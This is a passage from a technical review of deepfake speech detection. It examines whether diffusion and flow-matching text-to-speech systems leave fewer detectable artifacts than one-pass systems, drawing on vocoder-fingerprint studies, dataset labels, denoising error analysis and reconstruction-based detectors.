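| ProDiff | Mel spectrogram | HiFi-GAN |
| DiffGAN-TTS | Mel spectrogram | HiFi-GAN |
| Matcha-TTS | Mel spectrogram (flow matching) | HiFi-GAN |
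| PFlow-TTS | Mel spectrogram (flow matching) | HiFi-GAN, in the DFADD dataset |
| F5-TTS | Mel spectrogram (flow matching) | Vocos or BigVGAN |
| CosyVoice2 | Mel spectrogram (flow matching) | A one-pass decoder that ends in an inverse STFT |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | Internal values of a neural codec | The codec's decoder |
| StyleTTS 2 | A style vector | A one-pass decoder |
| WaveGrad 2 | The waveform | The diffusion model itself |
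| VITS | Nothing | Its built-in HiFi-GAN generator |

The table follows Popov et al. on Grad-TTS, Mehta et al. on Matcha-TTS and Chen et al. on F5-TTS, who built those systems. Firc et al. list the components of ProDiff, DiffGAN-TTS and WaveGrad 2, and Du et al. describe PFlow-TTS, NaturalSpeech 2 and StyleTTS 2. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of how well people recognize fake voices, classes CosyVoice as flow matching. The details of CosyVoice2's decoder come from Liu and Liu.

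Nine of the ten systems end in a one-pass decoder. The exception, WaveGrad 2, denoises the waveform directly and is very slow. Popov and colleagues also tried this by replacing the network in Grad-TTS with one like WaveGrad's, so that a single diffusion model generated sound from the encoded text. The speech was fair but couldn't compete with the standard version's, so they left this version out of their listening test.

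In StyleTTS 2, the diffusion model generates a style vector, a short list of numbers that describes the manner of speaking. Du and colleagues explain that a decoder combines this vector with the speech sounds, a pitch curve and a loudness curve, and outputs the waveform. All the fine structure of the audio comes from the decoder, so the diffusion model has very little to do with the sound itself. StyleTTS 2 also uses WavLM as a discriminator during training, and WavLM is one of the self-supervised encoders on which researchers build detectors. If StyleTTS 2's speech is hard to detect, that training could be the reason, rather than denoising.

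The StyleTTS 2 clips in DFADD may not involve diffusion at all. Du and colleagues set two parameters, *α* and *β*, to 0 to make the fakes as similar as possible to the original speaker. These parameters control how much of the style comes from the diffusion model rather than the reference recording, so at 0 the diffusion model's output should have no effect.

Shared decoders also complicate comparisons between groups of systems. Of the five TTS systems that Firc and colleagues class as diffusion synthesizers, four use HiFi-GAN. Of their four non-diffusion systems, two use WaveGlow, one uses MelGAN, and the fourth is VITS. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the difference between HiFi-GAN and WaveGlow. WaveGlow had by far the strongest tonal artifacts of the vocoders that Negroni and colleagues tested. In DFADD, the Grad-TTS and PFlow-TTS clips both come from a HiFi-GAN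 trained on the same collection of voices, so a detector trained on Grad-TTS could catch PFlow-TTS just by recognizing the vocoder.

For most diffusion systems, then, the premise is false for the waveform decoder, though it could still be true for the acoustic model. A spectrogram generated by denoising may well lack the over-smoothing of one-pass acoustic models. Whether that helps a fake evade detection depends on how much detectors rely on the artifacts of each stage.

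### Systems with the wrong label

Some systems that detection researchers call diffusion models don't denoise anything. Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *DiffSSD*, present a dataset of 70,000 fake clips, made with eight "diffusion-based" open-source systems and two commercial ones. At least three of the eight don't belong there:

| System | Clips in DiffSSD | How others classify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
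| OpenVoice 2 | 25,000 | Voice conversion |
| XTTS v2 | 5,000 | A language model with a VITS decoder |
| YourTTS | 5,000 | An end-to-end system, listed with VITS |

The classifications of OpenVoice 2 and XTTS come from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, and that of YourTTS comes from Mao and colleagues. YourTTS in fact extends VITS, and all three systems produce their waveforms with HiFi-GAN-type decoders. The confusion over XTTS may come from Tortoise, an earlier system that it builds on and that uses diffusion.

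These three systems supply half of the fakes in DiffSSD and 14,000 of the 22,000 in its training portion. Another 10,000 clips come from ElevenLabs and PlayHT, whose commercial systems can't be checked in the same way. The remaining 25,000 come from five diffusion systems, of which only WaveGrad 2, with 5,000 clips, denoises the waveform. A detector's overall error rate on DiffSSD therefore mostly reflects its errors on speech made in other ways.

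Bhagtani and colleagues illustrate the difference between conventional and recent synthetic speech with two spectrograms of the same sentence. The conventional example is A11 from ASVspoof 2019, which generates its waveform with Griffin-Lim, and the recent one is from ElevenLabs. The visible differences may be due more to Griffin-Lim than to diffusion.

*AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors on many datasets, repeats the label, listing DiffSSD's generation method only as "Diffusion". *Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (2026) uses DiffSSD to trace fakes to their generators. The label does less harm there because tracing treats each generator separately.

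A system with several stages can have more than one correct label. Mao and colleagues list CosyVoice among the systems that combine a codec with a language model, while *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* lists it under flow matching. CosyVoice uses a language model and then flow matching.

*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes MeloTTS as an end-to-end adversarial system with phase patterns typical of GAN upsampling. Yet when Liu and Liu tested a detector on generators left out of its training, this one-pass system was the hardest to detect and CosyVoice was the easiest. That is the opposite of what the argument about diffusion would lead us to expect, although tests of seven systems with one small detector can't settle the matter.

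### Naming the model behind a fake

Training a classifier to identify which model made a clip can show what each stage leaves in the audio. The classifier can only succeed if the model leaves a fingerprint, a pattern of artifacts specific enough to distinguish it from other models.

Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, looked for the fingerprints of eight vocoders. They used the same acoustic model with each, so only the vocoder varied. Four of the vocoders were GANs. The others were WaveNet and LPCNet, which generate audio sample by sample, and two signal-processing methods, STRAIGHT and Griffin-Lim. The best classifier, a convolutional network with LFCC features, had an F1 score of 99.99% on 28,000 Chinese clips from speakers who weren't in its training data. This shows that other kinds of vocoder leave fingerprints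 too, not only GANs, though none of the eight used diffusion.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023) then studied both stages in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*. They trained three acoustic models (FastSpeech 2, Tacotron 2 and the diffusion model Grad-TTS) on 262 hours of English speech from 1,230 people. They also trained 14 GAN vocoders of four types (HiFi-GAN, Parallel WaveGAN, Multiband MelGAN and StyleMelGAN) on the same recordings. Vocoders of the same type differed only in their random starting weights or in how many clips they processed at a time during training. The classifier was again a convolutional network, which took as input 20 LFCCs for each of up to 500 frames.

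| What the classifier names | Made the training clips | Made the test clips | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of vocoder | One vocoder of each type | The same vocoders | 98.44% |
| Type of vocoder | One vocoder of each type | Other vocoders of the same types | 91.20% |
| Individual vocoder | Four Parallel WaveGANs with different starting weights | The same vocoders | 95.73% |
| Acoustic model | Three acoustic models, one HiFi-GAN | The same systems | 99.79% |
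| Acoustic model | Three acoustic models, three vocoders | The same systems | 98.99% |
| Acoustic model | Three acoustic models, one HiFi-GAN | The same acoustic models, two unknown vocoders | 10.05% |
| Type of vocoder | Tacotron 2, four vocoders | FastSpeech 2, the same vocoders | 98.42% |

The classifier could still identify the vocoder when the acoustic model changed, but it couldn't identify the acoustic model when the vocoder changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vocoder's fingerprint is dominant and can hide the acoustic model's. They think this is plausible because the vocoder comes last and generates the waveform directly.

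The average F1 score of 10.05% and recall of 25.01% show that the classifier apparently gave almost every clip from an unknown vocoder the same label. In the acoustic-model experiments, the training clips included real speech, so the classifier chose among four classes. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a recall of 100% for one class and 0% for the others, or 25% on average. Its precision for that one class is 25%, which makes its F1 40% for that class and 0% for the others, or 10% on average.

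The classifier failed completely, but the acoustic model's traces may still have been in the audio. It had trained on speech from only one vocoder, so it couldn't learn which features stay the same when the vocoder changes. With three known vocoders in the training data, it identified the acoustic model almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues did not train it on several vocoders and then test it on a new one, which would have been a fairer test of whether the traces survive.

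The fingerprints also don't seem to consist only of the fixed tones that upsampling produces. Slowing the test clips to 0.9 times their original speed, which would shift any tone, lowered the F1 score for identifying vocoders only from 98.42% to 91.07%. Reverberation lowered the score more, to 86.03%, and white noise had almost no effect.

The result with a single HiFi-GAN is the most relevant to the second premise. An average F1 of 99.79% over four classes means that no class scored below about 99.2%, so Grad-TTS was about as recognizable as the two acoustic models that don't use diffusion. Grad-TTS left something in the final waveform that distinguished it from the other models and from real speech, but we can't tell from the experiment whether this was a trace of denoising or something else, such as how the model times speech.

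### Tracing the evidence in F5-TTS

Identifying which model generated a fake voice is a different task from detecting that the voice is fake. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied detection in a system that combined F5-TTS with BigVGAN. They found that the acoustic stage (F5-TTS) mattered more than the vocoder (BigVGAN).

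The experiment used three versions of each real recording. The first was only resampled to 24 kHz. The second was rebuilt from the recording's spectrogram by the BigVGAN vocoder. For the third, F5-TTS generated a new spectrogram from the transcript, using a different recording of the same speaker as its voice sample, and the same BigVGAN model converted it into a waveform. The second version therefore contains traces of the vocoder only, while the third contains traces of both F5-TTS and the vocoder.

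They tested these clips on three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. Two of them use XLS-R with different classifiers, SLS and Mamba. AASIST-L, a smaller version of AASIST, works directly on the waveform. The LibriSpeech test used 800 recordings from 40 speakers, and the VCTK test used 1,354 clips from 68 speakers. These are the EERs:

| Real speech from | Version | SLS | Mamba | AASIST-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
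| LibriSpeech | Resampled | 45.25% | 47.88% | 49.88% |
| LibriSpeech | Re-vocoded | 38.00% | 38.63% | 50.63% |
| LibriSpeech | F5-TTS | 15.46% | 12.38% | 28.75% |
| VCTK | Resampled | 51.26% | 49.93% | 49.93% |
| VCTK | Re-vocoded | 45.94% | 45.27% | 51.33% |
| VCTK | F5-TTS | 3.45% | 4.36% | 28.95% |

AASIST-L did no better than chance at detecting speech that had only been re-vocoded with BigVGAN, and the other two detectors did little better on VCTK. Error rates fell sharply when F5-TTS generated the spectrogram. Shin and colleagues calculate that, for the two XLS-R detectors, this drop was larger than the one from re-vocoding alone by a factor of about three on LibriSpeech and eight to nine on VCTK.

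The ratio for LibriSpeech depends on the starting point. The researchers compared resampled clips with the originals, but re-vocoded clips with the resampled ones. If the vocoder had changed nothing, the re-vocoded and resampled clips would have been identical, and the detector's EER would have been 50%. Measured from that 50%, re-vocoding lowered the EER of SLS by 12 points, and the acoustic stage lowered it by another 23. The acoustic stage still contributes more, but only about twice as much. On VCTK, changing the starting point makes little difference.

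The choice of vocoder matters much more. F5-TTS also works with Vocos, and Shin and colleagues measured how well SLS detects real speech after re-vocoding with each:

| Vocoder | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigVGAN | 38.00% | 45.94% |
| Vocos | 12.00% | 22.01% |

On LibriSpeech, SLS detected real speech re-vocoded with Vocos better than complete fakes made with F5-TTS and BigVGAN. Vocos alone lowers the EER from 50% to 12%, so the acoustic stage could lower it by at most another 12 points. On VCTK, Vocos lowers the EER by 28 points, leaving at most 22 for the acoustic stage. In a system that uses Vocos, the vocoder would therefore probably matter more for detection than the acoustic stage, but Shin and colleagues report no EERs for complete F5-TTS speech with Vocos. They chose BigVGAN for their main experiment because it left less evidence.

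The comparison also casts some doubt on the idea that detectors mainly use upsampling tones. BigVGAN has transposed convolutions and Vocos has none, yet SLS detected Vocos much more easily. Vocos may leave tones of another kind through its inverse STFT, but it may equally leave traces unrelated to tones.

### What "the acoustic stage" includes

Re-vocoded speech and F5-TTS speech differ in everything that changes when a network generates the spectrogram, including pauses, rhythm, intonation and loudness as well as any artifacts of flow matching. Shin and colleagues say that their comparison can't separate these. All three detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, where the length of the silences alone is a strong clue to whether a clip is fake, so timing could account for part of the difference.

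Loudness clearly affects one detector, AASIST-L. Changing only the volume of the F5-TTS clips raised its EER on LibriSpeech from 28.75% to 40.88%. A similar adjustment on VCTK hardly affected any of the detectors.

The real speech used in the test also greatly affects the error rate. For the same F5-TTS and BigVGAN system, SLS had an EER of 3.45% on VCTK, 15.46% on LibriSpeech and 35.33% on VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches. The real speech in ASVspoof 2019 comes from VCTK, so the detector did best on the kind of real speech it was trained on. Someone who tested only on VoxPopuli might conclude that flow matching leaves few traces, even though the error rate for the same system was far lower on VCTK.

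The study has no one-pass acoustic model for comparison either. FastSpeech 2 with the same BigVGAN might be easier or harder to detect than F5-TTS. The results show that the acoustic stage can give a fake away even when it uses flow matching, but not whether flow matching makes this more or less likely.

### Changing the acoustic model alone

Shin and colleagues then fine-tuned F5-TTS, the acoustic model, against discriminators much like those of a GAN vocoder, and left BigVGAN unchanged. The discriminators' "real" examples were recordings re-vocoded with BigVGAN, so the vocoder's traces couldn't give a fake away. The training didn't use any of the three detectors. Each update ran all 32 sampling steps and sent corrections back through them, so the result is a flow-matching model with some GAN training.

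Every detector made more errors on the fine-tuned version, on both LibriSpeech and VCTK. The increase in EER ranged from 0.64 points (SLS on VCTK) to 18.92 points (AASIST-L on LibriSpeech), although part of the increase on LibriSpeech came from a change in loudness. Automatic measures of naturalness, speaker similarity and word errors stayed about the same.

A higher error rate could mean that the evidence had gone or that the detectors didn't know what to look for. To find out, the researchers trained SLS further on about 2,580 real clips and as many fakes from the fine-tuned F5-TTS. They did this once with LibriSpeech and once with VCTK, then tested both versions on other speakers. The table gives the EERs on LibriSpeech:

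| Test clips | Original SLS | After training on LibriSpeech | After training on VCTK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-vocoded real speech | 38.00% | 40.79% | 35.46% |
| Original F5-TTS | 15.46% | 1.42% | 5.92% |
| Fine-tuned F5-TTS | 19.42% | 1.71% | 7.46% |

After a small amount of training on new data, the detector easily caught the fakes, including those from the original F5-TTS, which were not in that data. It still performed poorly on re-vocoded real speech, so it must have learned something about speech from F5-TTS itself rather than mainly learning to recognize BigVGAN. A high error rate on a new system is therefore poor evidence that the system's speech lacks usable artifacts.

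The extra training made SLS less accurate on two datasets. After training on LibriSpeech, its EER rose from 2.87% to 8.35% on the LA part of ASVspoof 2021, and from 7.46% to 10.66% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. Training on VCTK raised the EERs less, to 3.35% and 9.53%. Shin and colleagues retrained only this detector and studied only one acoustic model.

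Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable TTS*, instead fine-tuned F5-TTS to make its speech easy to recognize, so that a company could trace clips to its own model without adding a watermark. Over ten rounds, they trained F5-TTS to produce speech that a paired detector could identify more easily, then trained the detector on the new speech. The vocoder again stayed fixed.

The detector had to pick out F5-TTS speech from a mixture of real recordings and speech from three other TTS systems. Its EER was 11.50%, compared with 18.99% for an ordinary detector of the original F5-TTS. Part of the gain may come from training the detector with a second type of fake as a counterexample, since the ordinary detector had only real speech for contrast. The method did not reduce sound quality. Zhao and colleagues also state that it works after a change of vocoder, but they report no experiment with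 a different vocoder. Zhang and colleagues' classifier failed after such a change.

### How both results can hold

Zhang and colleagues found that the vocoder's fingerprint dominates, but Shin and colleagues found more evidence in the acoustic stage. A simple example shows that these results are compatible. Suppose a classifier measures a single number that is 0 for real speech, and each synthesis stage adds to it. Three acoustic models add 1, 2 and 3. Vocoder A adds 5 and vocoder B adds 8.

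| | Acoustic model 1 | Acoustic model 2 | Acoustic model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With vocoder A | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| With vocoder B | 9 | 10 | 11 |

A classifier trained only on vocoder A learns that 6, 7 and 8 stand for the three acoustic models. If it picks the nearest known value, it labels every clip from vocoder B as acoustic model 3. The acoustic models still add what they did before, but the classifier can no longer use it. A classifier trained on both vocoders can learn all six values and identify the acoustic model every time.

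Naming the vocoder is easier. A classifier trained on acoustic model 1 learns that 6 means vocoder A and 9 means vocoder B. With acoustic model 2 the values are 7 and 10, which are still closest to 6 and 9 respectively, so the classifier names the right vocoder. This example reproduces the main pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results, including the classifier that gave the same answer for almost everything.

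Now suppose a better vocoder adds only 0.5. Re-vocoded real speech then has a value of 0.5, which is hard to tell from real speech at 0. An acoustic model that adds 3 raises the value to 3.5, so most of the evidence comes from the acoustic stage, as in Shin and colleagues' results for BigVGAN. If the vocoder added 5 instead, most of the evidence would come from the vocoder, as it probably would with Vocos.

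Real detectors use many features at once, and the effects of the two stages don't simply add up. The example also leaves out a difference between telling synthesis models apart and detecting fakes. A flaw shared by all acoustic models, such as pauses that are too regular, would be useless for telling them apart but very useful for detecting fakes. Likewise, features that make two vocoders easy to distinguish don't help much to detect a fake if they also vary among real recordings because of microphones or rooms.

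A developer who replaces an old vocoder with BigVGAN may therefore make a system's speech much harder to detect without changing the acoustic model. If the developer switches to diffusion or flow matching at the same time, an evaluation of the complete system won't show which change made detection harder.

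## What repeated denoising leaves behind

The third premise of the argument is that repeated denoising leaves no artifacts as usable as those of one-pass synthesis. The way diffusion works gives some reason to doubt this. Each step can correct errors from earlier steps, but no later step corrects the errors of the last one, and the quietest details of a signal form only in the last few steps.

### Loud parts first, quiet parts last

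The noise in a diffusion model is equally strong at all frequencies, while speech is much weaker at high frequencies than at low ones. The high frequencies therefore disappear first when the forward process adds noise to a waveform, and are the last to return when a program reverses the process to generate speech.

Suppose the speech in some frequency band has *S* times the power that pure noise has in the same band. At step *t*, the speech that remains has a power of *a*ₜ*S* and the noise has a power of 1 − *a*ₜ. The two are equal when *a*ₜ = 1/(1 + *S*). With the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, this happens at very different times for different bands:

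| Power of the speech relative to pure noise | *a*ₜ when speech and noise are equal | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 485 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 259 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.9999 | 1 |

During generation, the strongest of these bands rises above the noise about halfway through, and the weakest only at the last step. The noise is as strong during a pause as during a loud vowel, so breaths and the faint sound of the room also appear late.

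This order holds for vocoders such as DiffWave, which denoise the waveform. Most diffusion TTS systems denoise a mel spectrogram instead, and spectrograms usually store the logarithm of the energy. On that scale, a faint hiss at 7 kHz can vary as much as a loud vowel at 500 Hz. The noise first hides the spectrogram's fine texture, meaning the small differences between neighboring values. Errors in the last denoising steps should therefore affect the texture at all audio frequencies, and the vocoder turns the flawed texture into sound.

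### Errors that no later step corrects

An error of 0.1 in the predicted noise changes the estimate of the clean signal by 0.1 · √((1 − *a*ₜ)/*a*ₜ):

| *a*ₜ | Error in the estimated clean signal |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

The large errors at the top of the table do little damage, because the program moves only a short way towards each estimate before it makes a new one. By the end, the error falls to 0.01. If the signal has an average power of 1, an error this size is negligible for a loud vowel. But a detail with 1/10,000 of the average power has an amplitude of only 0.01, so the error is as large as the detail.

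Even a perfect network would lose some quiet detail, because the averaging problem returns in the last step, which simply outputs the network's estimate. If a detail follows a bell curve with power *S*, the estimate keeps only this share of its power:

*a*ₜ*S* / (*a*ₜ*S* + 1 − *a*ₜ).

For a detail with *S* = 1/10,000, the share is one half if the last step starts at *a*ₜ = 0.9999, but only about 1% if it starts at 0.99. A schedule with too large a final step can thus erase quiet details almost completely.

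Flow matching has the same weakness, since the last step of Euler's method also ends exactly at the network's estimate. F5-TTS makes its early steps small, which helps it speak the right words but leaves larger steps for the end. With 32 steps, the last one covers 4.9% of the path, compared with 3.1% for even spacing. If the spectrogram values had an average power of 1, texture with a power of 1/1,000 would keep about 27% of its power in that last step, compared with about 49% for even spacing. Real spectrograms don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

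Denoising can also leave too much energy in the quiet parts. At *a*ₜ = 0.99 the noise has an amplitude of 0.1, and a network that removes only nine-tenths of it leaves noise with an amplitude of 0.01 in the finished speech. This may explain the background static that WaveGrad produced when its schedule lacked very small amounts of noise at the clean end. It would also be consistent with the lower signal-to-noise ratios that Firc and colleagues found in diffusion speech. A detector that checks only for missing high frequencies could fail to catch such speech, because the leftover noise fills in those frequencies.

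Classifier-free guidance may also cause artifacts. In the example with +1 and −1, its effect on each estimate fades by the end because the data contain no other values. But many properties of speech vary continuously. Suppose one such property follows a bell curve centered on 1 for the requested voice and another, equally wide, centered on 0 for speech in general. With a guidance strength of *α* = 2, an ideal model then produces values around 1 + 2 · (1 − 0) = 3, far from what the real speaker would produce. The overshoot should be smaller in practice, because speech in general varies much more than one person's speech. Still, guidance could exaggerate whatever distinguishes the requested voice from the average. Developers can change the guidance strength without retraining the model, so one model can leave different traces at different settings.

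### What researchers found in images

Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, measured several of these effects in images. They compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photos. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the real photos. The best existing detector, which had been trained on a single GAN, caught 99.7% of GAN images on average but only 25.7% of diffusion images.

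The researchers then trained new detectors. Each was almost perfect on images from the generators it was trained on, including the diffusion models, so diffusion images clearly contain artifacts that a detector can use. But a detector trained on all five GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images.

Ricker and colleagues think that GAN images have strong artifacts of their own and weaker ones that they share with diffusion images. A detector trained on GAN images learns the strong artifacts first and can do well without learning the weaker ones. Training on diffusion images forces a detector to learn the weaker ones, so it can also detect GAN images. If the same is true of speech, failure on diffusion speech would be partly due to training on fakes that were too easy to detect.

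The frequency spectra of the images support this explanation. Images from all five GANs had a regular grid in their spectra, the two-dimensional counterpart of the tones that upsampling adds to audio. Images from four of the diffusion models had almost no grid. The exception was LDM, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then produces the picture with an adversarially trained decoder. Most diffusion TTS systems have a similar structure, with a vocoder in place of the image decoder.

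All five diffusion models tended to produce images with too little energy near the top of the frequency range. To find out where the energy was lost, the researchers followed one model, ADM, through its 1,000 denoising steps. The images' spectrum was closest to that of real photos about ten steps before the end, and the remaining steps removed too much high-frequency detail. Stopping early didn't help hide the fakes, because the images still contained visible noise.

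They attribute the missing detail to the training loss. Ho and colleagues' simplified loss gives the late steps of generation much less weight than the original bound on the log-probability does. In the original bound, step 10, which is near the end of generation, has about 13 times the weight of step 500, calculated with Ricker and colleagues' formula and Ho and colleagues' schedule. ADM also predicted the noise least accurately in these late steps.

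Using more sampling steps preserved more high-frequency detail and made the images harder for a simple classifier to detect. One would expect this if large final steps erase quiet detail.

The same kind of classifier, using pixels or frequencies, whichever worked better, correctly classified an average of 90.9% of images in the GAN tests and 63.1% in the diffusion tests. Guessing would give 50%. So the premise is partly right for these images. Diffusion left weaker artifacts, but a larger neural network could still learn to detect them almost perfectly.

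Those artifacts were also fragile. A detector fine-tuned on diffusion images caught at least 99.7% of the images from each model, but at most 14.6% after the researchers added noise to them. This could be because diffusion models use noise to generate images. A simpler possibility is that the detector's training included blurred and compressed images but no noisy ones.

The loss of high frequencies isn't universal either. ADM produced images with too much high-frequency energy when it was trained on a more varied collection of photos. It used 250 sampling steps for those images instead of 1,000, which might explain the difference.

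### Quiet detail in synthetic speech

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, made a related measurement in speech. They divided clips of about four seconds into 64,800 points, each representing one frequency at one moment, and counted how many fell into each range of loudness. The clips came from two datasets in which the real and fake versions have the same speakers and words. Together the datasets cover 13 vocoders, including DiffWave and WaveGrad.

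Real and fake speech had similar numbers of loud points. Below −60 decibels, real speech generally had more points, in some ranges more than twice as many. WaveRNN, which added energy at high frequencies, was the exception. The two diffusion vocoders therefore fit the prediction that denoising loses quiet detail, but the GANs lost it too.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to many kinds of generator. Losses that measure the distance between real and generated speech give more weight to loud components, where errors are usually larger, so a network can reproduce quiet detail poorly with little effect on the loss. Small phase errors also matter more at high frequencies, where speech is usually quiet.

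In one of the datasets, the researchers also checked which frequencies lacked quiet points, and the gap was widest at about 5,000 to 7,000 Hz. That dataset contains GANs and WaveGlow but no diffusion vocoder, so the result confirms that quiet detail goes missing at fairly high frequencies but doesn't link the loss to denoising. The counts also don't compare different numbers of sampling steps, so they can't show whether extra steps restore quiet detail in speech as they do in images.

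The researchers then tested five commercial voice-cloning services, including ElevenLabs and PlayHT:

| Loudness of the points | Average number in real speech | Average number in cloned speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 2,308 | 1,325 |
| Medium | 25,010 | 26,689 |
| Loud | 8,610 | 8,386 |

The cloned speech had 43% fewer quiet points, while the other two counts differed by less than 7%. The services don't reveal how they generate speech, so the gap can't be attributed to any one method. Background noise in a real recording can also affect the measurement by turning quiet points into louder ones.

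Liu and colleagues also built a detector around this difference. It splits a spectrogram into layers, starting with only the quietest points and adding louder ones in each layer. They tested it on vocoders left out of its training, including the two diffusion vocoders. The average EER fell from 8.6% with four layers to 4.6% with eight. Using ten layers lowered it only slightly more, to 4.2%.

Another way to locate artifacts is to compare a real recording with a re-vocoded copy of it, point by point. *GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 5,100 recordings and four vocoders. The researchers divided the difference at each point by the loudness of the real recording, which gives quiet regions more weight. They laid a grid of 16 cells over each spectrogram and found the three cells with the most large differences. Any two HiFi-GAN clips typically shared two of these three cells,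 as did any two WaveGlow clips. Clips from Hn-NSF and from NSF-HiFi-GAN usually shared only one with another clip from the same vocoder. Some vocoders evidently leave artifacts in much the same places each time.

GRIDEX is a model that generates explanations of suspected fakes for analysts. It receives an image of the fake's spectrogram, without the real recording, and picks the three most suspicious cells. For each cell, it outputs whether the cell contains speech, the frequency range and type of sound the artifact affects, and a description of what looks wrong. This makes each claim easier to check than a general comment on the whole clip.

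GRIDEX's accuracy is still low. It found 38.6% of the correct cells, compared with 24.1% for the best general-purpose model and about 19% for random choice. When Do and colleagues supplied the correct cells, 52.2% of its statements about speech, frequency and type of sound were right, compared with 33.3% when it had to choose the cells itself. It explains only clips that another detector has already flagged, so it may offer a plausible explanation for a false alarm.

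None of the four vocoders uses diffusion. Repeating the comparison with DiffWave would be a fairly direct test of whether denoising errors are concentrated in quiet, high-frequency regions. This test would be harder with a complete TTS system, because the generated speech would differ from the recording in timing and intonation as well as in the details of the sound.

### Detection by reconstruction

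A diffusion model can also be used to detect fakes, because it should reproduce generated data more closely than real data. Suppose real values are scattered around +1 and −1, but a model has learned to generate only those two numbers. If we add a little noise to a real value of 0.8 and let the model remove it, the result will be 1, an error of 0.2. The same process returns a generated value of 1 as 1, with no error.

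DIRE, an image detector, introduced this approach for diffusion images. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, explain how it works:

1. A diffusion model runs its ODE from the clean end to the noisy end, which turns the image into noise.
2. It runs the ODE in the normal direction, which turns the noise back into an image.
3. The program subtracts the new image from the original at every pixel.
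4. A classifier, trained on such differences, decides whether the original was real.

With infinitely small steps, the first two stages would cancel out and return any image exactly. DIRE therefore depends on the errors from using a limited number of steps. These errors are usually smaller for generated images.

Other detectors use different parts of the model. LaRE² adds noise once to a compressed version of the image and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. AEROBLADE compresses the image with the encoder of a latent diffusion model, rebuilds it with the decoder and measures the difference, without running any diffusion steps. It therefore detects diffusion images by how well the decoder reproduces them, rather than by traces of denoising. A detector of diffusion speech could likewise succeed by recognizing the vocoder.

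All three detectors worked well on unmodified images, but Jiang and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could defeat them, even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use.

In July 2026, Mo, Liu and colleagues applied reconstruction to speech in *Audio-Anchored Fusion of Multi-Ratio DiT Reconstruction Residuals*. They trained a flow-matching model, based on the network in F5-TTS, to fill in hidden parts of mel spectrograms, using about 2.55 million real recordings and no fakes. To examine a clip, the system hides a random 50%, 75% and 90% of the spectrogram in turn, and the model fills in the gaps in 16 steps. The differences between the original and each reconstruction form three maps of the model's errors.

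A second network then combines these maps with features from WavLM. It trains on fakes from eight systems in ASVspoof 5, so the complete detector depends on known fakes even though its flow-matching model doesn't.

Mo and colleagues found that, with 90% of the spectrogram hidden, the flow-matching model made larger average errors on real speech in some frequency bands and on fakes in others, even though it has learned what real speech is like. Unlike DIRE, the method doesn't rely on fakes having smaller errors. The band that best distinguished fakes also varied between the generators in ASVspoof 5, and it wasn't consistently a high one. Quiet high-frequency detail is therefore not a reliable clue for every generator, at least in this kind of reconstruction.

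Mo and colleagues tested the detector on new generators from ASVspoof 5 and on In-the-Wild. They trained each system three times from different random starting points. The table gives the average EERs:

| System | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM without reconstruction | 7.06% | 18.27% |
| WavLM with reconstruction as a correction | 6.89% | 15.33% |
| WavLM and reconstruction competing for weight | 7.16% | 25.30% |

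In the main run, the detector had EERs of 6.54% on ASVspoof 5 and 13.84% on In-the-Wild. Its average gain over WavLM alone is modest, and on In-the-Wild it beat WavLM alone in only two of the three runs. The systems also use different classifiers and training settings, so reconstruction may not be the only reason for the gain.

The system in the last row illustrates the danger of relying on reconstruction. Giving more weight to its reconstruction errors means giving less to WavLM. The system did about as well as the others on ASVspoof 5 but much worse on In-the-Wild. The size of a reconstruction error can depend on the speaker, the microphone and audio compression as well as on whether the speech is real. Mo and colleagues therefore built their detector so that it can reduce the weight of the reconstruction errors but not WavLM's. That system differs from theirs in other ways, so they don't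 attribute the whole gap to this choice.

Reconstruction is also slow, taking 2.37 seconds per clip to produce the three maps, about 100 times as long as the rest of the detection process. The EERs show that a flow-matching model's errors can contain some useful evidence, provided the detector doesn't depend on them too much. But the EERs cover many generators at once, so it's unclear from them whether the maps help more with diffusion speech than with other fakes.

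### How particular speech sounds turn out

Some flaws affect particular speech sounds, or phonemes. A "t" begins with a silent closure and ends in a short burst of air. Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, point out that the burst lasts only 5 to 20 milliseconds, while spectrogram frames usually cover 10 to 25. The spectrogram therefore smears the burst, and any vocoder has to estimate its exact shape, whether it works in one pass or by denoising. An "s" is difficult because it consists of random noise, and a generator can easily add a regular pattern to it. Vowels are smooth and periodic, so neural networks usually reproduce them well.

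Chhibber and colleagues built a detector with a separate component for each of 61 speech sounds. They trained versions of it that could use only one group of components and tested them on ASVspoof 2019, after trimming silences:

| Group of sounds | EER |
| --- | --- |
| Stops, such as "p", "t" and "k" | 6.6% |
| Affricates, such as "ch" | 7.0% |
| Nasals, such as "m" and "n" | 7.0% |
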